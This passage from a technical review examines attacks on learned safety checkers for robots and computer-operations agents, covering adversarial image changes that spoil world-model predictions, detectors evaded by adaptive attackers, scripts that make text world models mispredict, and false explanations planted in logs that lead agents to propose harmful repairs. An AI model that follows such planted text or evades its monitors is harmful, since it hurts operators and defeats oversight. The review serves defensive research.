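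Some controllers do seem to need the prediction at run time. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) compared versions of its model with and without the prediction, and those without it succeeded less often in all three comparisons. LingBot-VA may therefore have resisted a spoiled prediction because it made little use of it, and a controller that uses the prediction more could do worse.

When Lu and colleagues moved the patch to another corner of the image without redesigning it, FastWAM's success rate recovered to between 93.5% and 95%. They also report a test on a real robot arm, in which FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to zero and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. But their ethics statement says that all the experiments took place in simulation, so the real-arm figures need clarification before anyone relies on them.

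Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, found in simulation that a robot's predicted future can look right while its action is wrong.

### Spoiling a prediction and steering it

A smeared, implausible prediction would probably make the approval check refuse the movement, which is a false block if the movement was safe. To get an unsafe movement approved, an attack has to produce a prediction that looks acceptable.

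Chen and colleagues found it easy to spoil the model's predictions. With the smallest change they tried, their attack altered LingBot-VA's prediction about 60 times as much as random noise did. With somewhat larger changes, the predicted pictures showed smeared and doubled objects. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) report a similar result for models that generate video in response to a user's commands. Changes that a person couldn't see made the generated scenes incoherent, and the attacker didn't need to know which commands would follow.

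Steering a prediction to a chosen scene mostly failed. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much of the way the prediction moved:

share of the way = 1 − (distance from attacked prediction to target) / (distance from original prediction to target)

If the original prediction is 10 units from the target and the attacked one is 8 units away, the attack has covered a 0.2 share of the distance. When the target was a different scene, the average share was 0.21. The predicted pictures still showed the original tabletop, and the verifier accepted none of the eight attempts as the chosen scene. The attacks did better when the target was the prediction for the same image with a different instruction, which was already close to the original prediction. They covered about half the distance, and the verifier accepted all five attempts as the target.

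Their explanation is that a prediction can go wrong in many ways, but few predictions both look natural and show one particular scene. That seems right, but an attacker who wants a false approval rarely needs a different scene. Making an obstacle appear a few centimetres from its true position may be enough.

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed in November, in *Spoofing the Latent State*, that small shifts of this kind work. They attacked LeWorldModel, which receives the current camera image and a picture of the goal. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. The model then predicts the outcome of many candidate series of movements, and the planner picks the series whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal's numbers. In the main task, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into position.

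Bhosikar and colleagues altered the goal image so slightly that it looked the same, but the encoder represented the block in a different position. The success rate fell from 87.0% to 32.3% over 300 runs. The table shows results for this task and three other simulated tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random noise, larger than the attack | Altered goal picture | Undisguised picture of the false goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
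| Push a block | 87.0% | 87.7% | 32.3% | 18.3% |
| Move between two rooms | 86.0% | 87.2% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Reach with an arm | 61.2% | 60.4% | 29.6% | 17.6% |
| Move a cube | 70.0% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

The last column shows roughly the most damage a false goal of this kind can do, and the attack came close to it in two tasks. The cube results fell least, largely because the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of runs. In the block task, a somewhat larger change left the block nearer the false position than the true one in 65% of runs, so the attacker was steering the robot and not just confusing it.

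When the goal picture is altered, the model's predictions can be entirely correct, but the planner compares them with the wrong goal. Similarly, a water tank's check fails if somebody changes the stored limit from 90% to 100%. Altering the live camera images instead gave a similar result, with success at 35.3%. In that case, the predictions are wrong because they start from a false position of the block.

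This is better evidence than the LaDi-WM experiment that a planner can fail through its predictions, because LeWorldModel has no direct route from the image to the movement. Every choice depends on the encoded images and the predicted results. The error still begins in the encoder, and the predictor may be working correctly, like a correct grid model that receives a false estimate of the grid's state. Bhosikar and colleagues also assume a capable attacker, with full access to the encoder, which is public, and a way to produce a picture of the scene with the block moved. They altered digital images and did not test the attack on a physical scene.

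### Detecting a corrupted prediction

Chen and colleagues propose a detector that needs no extra training. LingBot-VA's video model produces a prediction by starting with noise and removing it in steps. The detector gives a finished prediction back to the model and measures how much the model would still change it. Spoiled predictions need more change than natural ones, which need little.

The reported result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen spoiled prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

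| Size of the change to the image | AUC | Spoiled predictions caught, with 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 0.89 | 62% |
| Medium | 1.00 | 100% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 100% |

The abstract reports only the 1.0 figure, but at the smallest image change the detector missed more than a third of the spoiled predictions. The tests covered eight tasks on LingBot-VA, whose success rate barely fell when its predictions were spoiled, but not the LaDi-WM planner, which did fail.

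Chen and colleagues then ran tests on four tasks in which the attacker took the detector into account. The more weight the attacker gave to hiding, the less the prediction moved from the original, which is how they measured damage.

| Weight given to hiding | Damage to the prediction | AUC of the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| Low | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 0.156 | 0.31 |
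| High | 0.064 | 0.06 |

An attacker does have to accept less damage to escape the detector, but the third row doesn't support their conclusion that the attacker has to give up the damage altogether. In that row, the detector did worse than guessing, and more than half of the damage remained. The remaining damage was also above 0.1, the level at which one setting of their verifier stopped accepting a prediction as faithful.

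An AUC close to zero also means that attacked predictions nearly always scored lower than genuine ones. An operator could add an alarm for suspiciously low scores, which might catch this attacker until they adapted again.

The detector looks for unnatural predictions, so it may miss a prediction that shows a natural scene with one object in the wrong place. LeWorldModel has a different monitor, called surprise, which compares the numbers predicted for the next image with those of the image that arrives. Surprise is a residual and, like other residuals, is weaker against consistent alterations. Bhosikar and colleagues found that it caught a single altered image every time. When they altered all the images consistently, it caught only 42 to 59% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It can't detect an altered goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal.

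Comparing a prediction with what happened next is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) shows examples in which a mismatch between the predicted and actual outcomes coincided with a failed grasp or a misplaced object. But this mismatch, like any residual, can be measured only after the robot has moved.

Another defence is to clean up the image before the model uses it. *TRAP* tested several standard ways of doing this, and all weakened the attack but none stopped it.

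### False blocks at a safety gate

Chen and colleagues also tested a gate that stops the robot when its prediction looks corrupted. In a three-run pilot, an attacker appeared able to make the gate stop nearly everything. In the full test of 179 runs, the success rate fell by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on how many false alarms the gate was set to allow. Chen and colleagues call this loss mild, though an operator might find the larger losses serious. The gate's AUC was 0.771, well below the 1.00 from the smaller detector tests.

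Most of those lost runs were probably false blocks. LingBot-VA still succeeded in 96.6% of runs when the attack spoiled its prediction, so stopping it did more harm than letting it continue. The gate let the attacker disrupt a controller that the same attack would otherwise have barely affected.

None of these experiments measured how often a gate approves a dangerous movement because of a false image. *WAtcher* is the closest to a working gate, but it was tested on accidents, not attacks. On a real robot arm, it reduced the number of runs with a staged hazard, such as knocking something over, from 43 to 6 out of 60. It raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. A version without predicted images had 13 hazardous runs, so here too the prediction added less than the other inputs.

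*WAtcher* also tested the gate with predicted images from an unrelated case, which gives a rough idea of what a false prediction alone could do. The gate's balanced accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points. Replacing the proposed movement lowered it by 36.8 points. However, an attacker would choose a more harmful prediction than a random one, and altering the camera image would falsify both the current view and the prediction.

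A check that doesn't use the predicted images could limit the damage. On the real arm, a collision check based on depth measurements left 19 of 60 runs hazardous, more than with *WAtcher* but far fewer than 43. Changes to a colour image don't necessarily affect a depth sensor, and adding a different kind of sensor is also among the better defences against spoofing in vehicles. But such a check mostly prevents collisions. In 400 simulated trials, a check based on exact geometry cut unintended contacts from 52 to 11, but it cut drops and slips only from 56 to 49. *WAtcher* cut drops and slips to 25, and its predicted images helped most with these hazards.

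## Simulated commands and planted log entries in computer operations

Agents that run or defend computer systems work mostly with text. They read logs and the output of earlier commands, then write new commands. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, lists what an agent can do through a command line, such as editing files, installing software, searching logs and connecting to other machines. Many of these actions leave lasting changes, so some researchers propose using a model to predict what a command will do before it runs. An attacker can exploit errors in that prediction, or mislead the agent by planting false text in the logs.

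### Predicting what a command will do

A text world model is a language model that predicts the text a computer would return for a proposed command, without running anything. It receives a description of the machine, the earlier commands with their output, and the proposed command.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes such a model, trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions in seven settings, including the command line, web pages and Android phones. The model's main purpose is to train agents, which can practise on a simulated computer when mistakes on a real one would be irreversible. The paper argues only in principle that predicting results also helps an agent choose its actions.

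A developer could also use a text world model as a checking model. Two of the simpler methods in *CARE* (2026) instead ask a language model for a one-word verdict on the command, "safe" or "dangerous". SafePred is closer to a text world model because it predicts the next screen in words.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the prediction can go wrong. A clean-up script empties a folder whose name it reads from a setting on the machine. On GitHub's automated build service, that setting points to the project's own files, and the world model predicts the result as if the same were true on the agent's machine. But the agent's machine doesn't have the setting, so the script deletes system programs instead. Because the predicted result looks harmless, the check wrongly approves the script.

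### How often the predictions were right

Imgrund and colleagues tested two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on deliberately difficult scripts. They had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, and ran each one on an isolated test machine for up to 30 seconds. The world models had to predict each script's exact output and its exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends and that normally shows whether it succeeded. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

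| What makes the script difficult | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | Meta: exit code | Meta: output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading appearance | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Planted instructions | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Long computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Unknown software or settings | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| The outside world | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
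| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All 700 scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

The exit-code results are less impressive than they look because 612 of the 700 scripts ended normally, so a program that always predicted success would have been right 87% of the time. The Qwen model did only slightly better than that, and Meta's did worse. Among the 88 scripts that ended in an error or ran out of time or memory, the Qwen model predicted the exit code correctly for about 47% and Meta's for about 2%. Both models lean towards predicting success, which makes them prone to miss the failures a check is meant to catch.

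In a separate timing test, Imgrund and colleagues let the scripts run for up to an hour. Both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. Meta's model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts and the Qwen model for 19%, although 21% were still running after an hour. The test apparently covered only the scripts with long computations, because 21% of all 700 scripts would be 147, and only 75 had exceeded the time or memory limit in the main test.

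### Errors that better models can't remove

Imgrund and colleagues consider four of the seven causes fundamental:

- **Running time.** No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. This is a proven result in mathematics, known as the halting problem. For one calculation, the Qwen model gave the correct answer, perhaps because it had seen it in training, but the real script hadn't finished after an hour.
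- **Chance.** Some results depend on random numbers or on which of several processes finishes first. The world model gives one result where several are possible.
- **Unknown configuration.** The same command can behave differently on two versions of an operating system. In one test, both models knew about a recently added command option, but the test machine ran an older version, on which the command failed.
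- **The outside world.** The result may depend on the time, a network connection or another company's server. Both models predicted that a particular network connection was active, when the test machine had no such connection.

The first two limits are the strictest. An operator can reduce the other two by giving the world model current facts about the machine, though a server can still fail between the prediction and the real command.

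Better models could in principle fix the other three causes. Very long outputs are difficult because language models lose count when they repeat themselves. Misleading scripts look like a well-known program but contain a small change, which in one example made a search run forever. The Qwen model detected this, while Meta's model gave the answer a correct search would have given.

The planted instructions were comments in the script that told the model to report a false result. They had little effect on the Qwen model, but Meta's model followed them in the example Imgrund and colleagues describe. The researchers suspect that a model trained to simulate programs learns to ignore comments, because comments don't change what a program does. But the planted instructions were fairly blunt and weren't tuned to the Qwen model, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

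### From a wrong prediction to an approved attack

*False Prophets* reports in its abstract that attackers can cause wrong predictions with a success rate of up to 95%. This figure matches the Qwen model's result on scripts that depend on the outside world, where only 5% of its predicted outputs were exactly right. The 95% from the timing test is a separate result.

As with forecasts, many such errors wouldn't affect an approval check. The world model will nearly always mispredict the output of a script that prints the current time, but that script is harmless. To get a harmful script approved, an attacker has to make the harmful step run only under a condition that the world model predicts wrongly. Imgrund and colleagues explain how this could happen, but they didn't measure how often it works.

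The researchers tested the two world models alone, without an agent or a rule for approving commands. They deliberately published no complete attack and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model. The study is good evidence that the predictions are unreliable on difficult scripts, but it gives no rate of false approvals.

The exit code is also a poor measure of harm. A command that deletes the wrong files normally returns a success code, so a check could predict the code correctly and still approve the deletion. To catch the error, it would also have to predict the effect on the files, which the test didn't score separately.

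Imgrund and colleagues also describe harms that don't require a false approval. When the Qwen model had to simulate a script that prints one word a million times, it wrote the word 18,380 times and never gave an exit code. A check that waits for an answer could stall, and the operator pays for all that text and pays again if the agent reads it. The world model keeps a record of everything it has been shown, including passwords since deleted from the real machine. An attacker might be able to recover these passwords by watching which commands the check lets through.

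### Recommendations for using a simulator

Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted and adding limits around them, but they didn't test whether these measures work.

One suggestion is to give the world model details such as the operating system, the processor and the current time, and let it look up more when it needs them. Developers would have to train it on the same kind of information, and could also train it on misleading scripts and planted instructions.

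The agent's software could remove comments and unused code before the simulation. It could also choose any random numbers and look up the date in advance, then give the same values to both the simulation and the real command. If only the simulation used these values, the real command might take a different path.

When the result depends on which process finishes first, the agent could request several predictions and treat disagreement as a warning. This check may miss errors because language models simulate randomness poorly. The Qwen model repeatedly predicted that processes would finish in the order the script listed them, so several predictions might agree and all be wrong.

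The simplest measure is to limit how much text the world model may write and how much time and memory the real command may use. A time limit stops an endless program even if no one predicted it would be endless. The limit can also stop a legitimate job halfway, which may leave the system in an unexpected state.

Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a virtual machine, which runs the command on a disposable copy of a computer, gives more reliable results than a world model, though it is less flexible. If the copy has the same software and settings as the real machine, it also removes much of the uncertainty about configuration. It still can't show how another company's server will respond later.

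### False explanations in logs

More accurate simulation doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood the problem it is trying to fix. Companies increasingly use agents to investigate faults in their computer systems. These agents read telemetry, including logs, performance figures and records of how requests move through the system, and then suggest a repair. The industry calls this AIOps (AI for IT operations). Schneier (2025) notes in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* that some of these tools apply fixes automatically.

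Outsiders can write part of that telemetry. When somebody requests a page that doesn't exist, for example, the web server may record the address they typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider should record such text faithfully, and that doing so shows an attacker's words to everyone who reads the log. A false reading from a power meter misreports the grid, but this log entry accurately records what the attacker sent, so checking the log for tampering doesn't help.

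Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built AIOpsDoom, an automated attack of this kind, and described it in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, first released in August 2025. The attacker has no account on the system and doesn't know how it works inside. The attack causes errors through the public website to get text chosen by the attacker into the telemetry. That text gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and proposes a repair that would weaken the system's security.

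Researchers tested the attack on three realistic sample applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. They combined these with two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs, which were adding an untrusted source of software, returning to an older version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. In 90% of trials, the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted.

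| Tested on | Success rate of the attack |
| --- | --- |
| Social network | 97% |
| Shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agents running GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents running GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel service was harder to attack because it recorded only the addresses of requests, in a form that garbled the planted text. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the two repairs matched, and found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The trials measured what the agents decided to do but didn't measure the damage those actions would cause.

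The attack's success depended on how the planted text was worded. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, none worked, even on the combination that had been easiest to attack. In about half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. The false explanations also got past two commercial-grade prompt-injection detectors every time, and past a third detector in 85% of cases. The Qwen world model's resistance to planted instructions is therefore less reassuring, because those instructions were also direct orders.

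The agents had no predictive check, and such a check might not have stopped the attack. A text world model could correctly predict that an older version of a program would install without errors. The check would then approve the command unless it also had a rule against versions with known security holes.

### Newer models and a different kind of false approval

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April, including some newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by planting harmful commands in cloud logs. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing harmful ran. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

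Recognising an attack didn't always make a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it issued a different command that the test classed as dangerous. Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with no planted text. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, most models stopped issuing the planted commands, but Llama still issued them in 30% of trials.

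The weakness extends beyond test systems of this kind. According to *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026), the security company Tenet showed in August that one leading coding agent followed instructions from a firewall's log in nine of ten attempts.

Planted text can also mislead a model that judges events instead of repairing faults. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, classify log entries as malicious or benign. Direct orders to call an attack benign never worked. When the planted text claimed to come from an administrator, the model called 68% of the malicious entries benign. Marking the log fields as untrusted data reduced that share to 15%.

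Written summaries were even easier to manipulate. Fake markers that made the log entry seem to end with a harmless verdict misled the model in 96% of cases. It usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it benign outright. A person who relied on such a summary to approve an action might never learn of the attack.

### Removing outsiders' text from the data

In AIOps, Pasquini and colleagues argue, an agent can usually do its job without reading what outsiders wrote. Their defence, AIOpsShield, uses this in three steps:

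1. Before the agent starts work, the defender sends harmless marked text through every known entry point of the application and finds out where it appears in the telemetry.
2. A language model writes patterns that recognise those places, and a person should check them.
3. While the agent is working, ordinary program code replaces any outsider's text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12".

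The same user always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. The original log remains available to human staff. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded.

The cleaning had little effect on ordinary repairs. On 12 test faults, with three attempts at each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without the defence and 17 with it. But the test was small, and the agent failed every attempt at five of the faults with or without the defence. Some real faults may depend on exactly what a user typed, and the cleaning would hide that from the agent.

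The repeated attacks weren't designed to defeat the defence. An attacker might find an entry point that the defender had missed, or one where the text has no regular structure for a pattern to match. The defender has an advantage here because they can read the application's code. Cleaning the telemetry also doesn't stop false text from reaching the agent by another route, such as a compromised tool.

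*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a telemetry format that keeps untrusted text separate from the facts an agent needs. No injection succeeded in 50 attempts against each version of the format, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be several percent.

It remains unclear how well the attack works on commercial products. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that such products usually process telemetry before using it, which might disrupt the planted text. The garbled addresses in the hotel service show that such disruption can happen, but the attack on that service still succeeded most of the time.

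### A fixed list of commands

Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage even when planted text deceives it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security agent that can't write commands. It reads alerts and picks from six kinds of action: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account or run a script the operator has prepared.

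The agent supplies only the action and its target, such as the address to block. Ordinary code checks that the target has the right form, inserts it into a ready-made command and checks the result. A person can then approve or reject the command. Planted instructions can't manipulate this code as they can a language model, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

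In a live test with three kinds of simulated intrusion, the system received 54 alerts and the agent proposed 41 actions. The agent correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In one case, it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong part of the alert, and the format check would have rejected that command. In the other four cases, it proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled an account. All 41 actions needed a person's approval and none ran, so the test doesn't show how the system behaves when it acts.

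The list would have excluded the three harmful repairs in the AIOpsDoom study, unless the operator had prepared a script for one of them. It also excludes many useful repairs. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that installing a security update, for instance, would require a longer list or a person's approval.

A fixed list doesn't ensure that the agent picks the right target. An important customer's address has the same form as an attacker's, so the format check would accept both. Planted text could therefore still cause an outage by leading the agent to block the customer.

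Koutidis and colleagues also put a language model in front of the agent to filter out planted instructions. The filter raised the share of 200 hostile inputs detected from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 ordinary log lines, but it increased the typical response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. Most of the hostile inputs were standard prompts for making a language model misbehave, some of them disguised, rather than plausible technical explanations like those in the AIOpsDoom study. The filter might therefore do much worse against that attack.

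With so few actions, an operator can write specific rules for each one. For example, a rule against blocking the company's own servers or main customers would work even if planted log entries misled the agent, as long as the attacker couldn't change the list of protected addresses.

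## Is the learned checker the weakest point?

The table sets the eight cases side by side.

| Case | What the attacker reached | Type of error | Learned checker? | What exposed the attack | World or laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet | The controller, between its program and the valves | Neither; it hid damage in progress | No | Outsiders' analysis of the code | World |
| fast16 | The simulation program in memory | Disputed | No | Outsiders' analysis of the code | World, effect unknown |
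| Power grid | Readings from solar installations | False approval | No | Smart meters on another route | Laboratory |
| Vehicles and drones | Satellite and laser signals | Both | Partly | Other sensors, ground radio aids | Both |
| Forecasters | Readings on their way to the model | Forecast error only | Yes | Detectors, in some tests | Laboratory |
| Maintenance agent | Sensor readings and manuals | Both | Learned predictor, physical rule around it | The engine's history, except for slow drifts | Laboratory |
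| Robots | Camera and goal images | Failed tasks, some false blocks | Yes | A detector, until the attack adapted | Laboratory |
| Computer operations | Scripts and log entries | Wrong predictions, harmful repairs | Yes for scripts; no check for logs | Running the scripts for real | Laboratory |

None of the cases involved an attack outside a laboratory on a learned checker that was vetting an agent's actions. That is weak evidence that such checkers are safe, because hardly anyone was using them when the real attacks took place. The column on exposure is more informative. Something the attacker hadn't falsified, such as a smart meter or a radio beam, usually exposed the attack. Detectors that examined only the altered data tended to fail once the attacker adapted to them.

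### Why a learned checker might be the weakest point

A checker adds protection only if it can be right when the agent is wrong, and that is unlikely when both depend on the same data. Wang and colleagues warn that models with shared data and internal representations fail together, and that a model's verdict on an agent is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of the agent. In some systems the same language model serves as both agent and checker, so a text that misleads one probably misleads the other.

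An attacker with a copy of a learned checker can also search for its errors in private. *ConfGuard* reports that in the maintenance tests, an attacker could evade the learned detector for unusual readings on every window tried, typically shifting the estimate of remaining life by 54 cycles undetected. An attacker may be able to reuse the result of one search in many attacks. Chen and colleagues calculated a single image change on one group of robot tasks and applied it to others, where it distorted the robot's predictions about five times as much as random noise did.

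The prediction may be more fragile than the rest of the model. In another of their tests, a small image change moved the predicted future about 25 times as far as it moved the model's reading of the current view, though the ratio fell to about 2 for the largest changes. With a physical equation, by contrast, an engineer can work out in advance what a false reading will do. If the water tank's level reads 15 points too low, the prediction will also be 15 points too low.

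Finally, an approval can remove existing caution. One of *ConfGuard*'s checks, used alone, made a sensor attack more successful because it overruled the agent's hesitant answers. An approval can make people less cautious too. CISA lists overreliance among the risks of AI in industrial plants because operators may miss safety information that the AI has missed.

### Why it might not be

Checks built from physical equations also fail when their inputs are false. Xia's grid check used the full equations and still approved 95% of the unsafe requests when the readings were false. Even without an attack, Rafy's check approved 30% of unsafe commands when the line ratings in its model were too high.

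Many of the attacks on learned models also need a lot of access or knowledge. The attack that ruined the robot planner required full knowledge of its models. By comparison, the attackers who planted false explanations in server logs had no account on the system, and the agents proposed the harmful repair in 90% of trials. Imgrund and colleagues needed only a script to make a world model predict wrongly, but they didn't measure how often a wrong prediction gets a harmful command approved.

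Removing the checker would leave the agent's errors unfiltered, including the unsafe commands that Rafy's check stopped. In *ConfGuard*'s cost model, when an attacker combined planted text with altered sensors, the average maintenance decision cost $55 with both checks and $587 with written instructions alone.

If a checker can only block commands, a false approval leaves the plant where it would have been without a checker, because the agent's command would have gone ahead anyway. A false approval gives the attacker something new only if the operator has given up another safeguard because of the checker, or if the agent has become less careful. False blocks, however, wouldn't happen without a checker.

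I would therefore put most of the danger in what operators give up in exchange for a learned checker.

### Measuring which point is weakest

The weakest point of a system is the cheapest route to a given harm. For an attacker who can keep trying, a rough measure is

cost of a route ≈ cost of getting access + (cost of one attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds)

Suppose each attempt with planted text takes 1 unit of effort and works once in 20 tries. Reaching a guarded meter takes 100 units, after which each attempt takes 1 unit and works 95% of the time. An attacker would then need about 20 units on average to succeed with text and about 101 to succeed with the meter, so the text is the weaker point despite its low success rate. If each failed attempt risks discovery, that risk should be counted as part of the effort of an attempt.

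This is why the success rates in the eight cases can't be ranked against each other. The 95% for the grid check and the 50% for the learned detector of unusual engine readings come from different tasks, with different attackers and different definitions of harm. Even within one system, success rates don't measure how hard it is to gain access. Without *ConfGuard*'s checks, altered sensors misled the maintenance agent more often than planted text did, but adding a false bulletin to a collection of manuals may be far easier than reaching an aircraft's sensor network.

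A fair test would use one agent, one kind of harm and one budget for the attacker, and would compare:

- the agent with no check, with a learned check, with a physical check and with both;
- false data that reaches only the agent, only the checker, or both;
- an attacker who knows each defence and adapts to it;
- the number of needed actions blocked, as well as the number of harmful ones approved.

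Xia's study comes closest to answering this. It tested adapted attacks against several checks on the same grid, but none of those checks was learned. If a learned checker and a physical one failed equally often when given the same false readings, the weak point would be the readings. If the learned checker failed much more often, or after much smaller changes to the readings, the weak point would be the learning.

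### A study of predictive guardrails

A learned checker may also disappoint when nobody is attacking it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this in November with four language models as agents. Some tasks were office work on a computer, with rules about tools and confidential data, and others were simulated household jobs. The study compared three arrangements:

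1. The agent acted without any predictions.
2. The agent could ask a world model for a prediction and was free to ignore it.
3. A gate checked proposed actions and sent any it blocked back for revision, much as SafePred does.

The table shows the safety score out of 100 for the office tasks, and the percentage of household jobs the agent finished with its safety confirmed.

| Agent | Office: none | Office: advice | Office: gate | Household: none | Household: advice | Household: gate |
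| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

On office tasks, the gate raised the safety score of all four agents, which is a better result than the paper's title suggests. But it also lowered the completion score by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra, while barely changing it for Gemini.

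The household results are mixed, and some of the differences may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower on the household jobs when advice was available, but it never asked for a prediction, so predictions can't have caused the drop. Compared with that drop, only Gemini's gain and perhaps GLM's loss with the gate are large enough to take seriously.

Letting agents choose whether to consult the world model did little to improve safety. In office work, the agents consulted it in 25 to 47% of tasks. They nearly always changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe.

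The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) as running without prediction in office tasks, and 3.2 times as many in household tasks. Much of this comes from rereading the history and the policies for every check.

### Risks that lie several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately on recorded runs. They had seven models judge whether a particular later action would break a rule, looking up to six actions ahead in office work and up to three in household jobs.

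Overall accuracy was often high because most actions are harmless, but several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the first step. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained to simulate computers, held up comparatively well when it judged a later step directly.

An attacker could exploit this by delaying the harm that follows a harmless-looking action. Checks like SafePred are meant to catch delayed harm. But these tests had no attacker, and the world model had to predict the agent's future actions as well as their effects. An attacker who wants the harm to arrive five steps later would also have to predict those actions.

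### What the corrupted predictions imply for an attacker

The study's most surprising result is that safety gains could persist when the researchers corrupted the predictions. However, four of the five corruptions changed only the explanation the agent received, by deleting it, garbling it or replacing it with irrelevant text or filler. They left the gate's verdict alone, so the result is limited evidence that the content of a prediction hardly matters.

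With Qwen as the agent, an irrelevant explanation raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered the completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. The agent still learned that the gate had blocked its action, but not how to correct the action. Gemini scored lower on both measures when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled. An attacker who can alter only the explanation would therefore mostly make the agent less useful.

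The fifth corruption reversed the verdicts. The next table shows its effect, along with results from a version in which the researchers ran the action in a separate copy of the environment instead of predicting its outcome. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score for office tasks.

| Source of the verdict | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
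| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100 / 4.7 |
| Real test in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

A reversed gate blocks whatever the model considers safe, which is presumably most actions. The agents got very little done and so broke few rules, which made the many false blocks look like an improvement in safety. An operator who watched only the safety score would have missed the problem, so the numbers of blocked actions and finished tasks matter too.

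A real attacker who wants a harmful action approved would change only the verdict on that action, rather than reverse every verdict. That single false approval would hardly move an average over hundreds of actions. The study didn't test such a targeted attack, so its finding that gains persist doesn't show that a gate would resist one. A high average score on any other benchmark doesn't show this either.

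In the last row, testing the action for real removes most of the error in predicting its immediate effect, yet only Gemini became clearly safer. The accuracy of the next-step prediction therefore seems not to have been the main limit for Qwen and GLM. This applies to ordinary mistakes, and an attacker could still make prediction the main problem.

The transcripts also suggest that a false low-risk forecast could influence the agent as well as the gate. In three office runs with optional advice, the agent prepared an action, received a forecast of zero risk and took it as confirmation. One of these agents filed a compliance report, and the evaluator found that the run had broken an access rule. Another had checked its facts beforehand and broke no rule. Zhao and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often agents react this way or whether the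 same agents would have been more careful without the forecast.

### Design rules and the official guidance

The evidence supports four rules for building such a check. Some already appear in the guidance on AI in industrial control that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025, before most of the experiments with agents.

**The checker should have inputs independent of the agent's.** Xia's smart-meter check is the best evidence for this, since it stopped most unsafe requests even when the attack was adapted to it. CISA recommends using alternative sensors to validate an AI system's output and to add points where a person can step in. It doesn't say that an automatic checker needs different data from the agent it checks, though that requirement is more important here.

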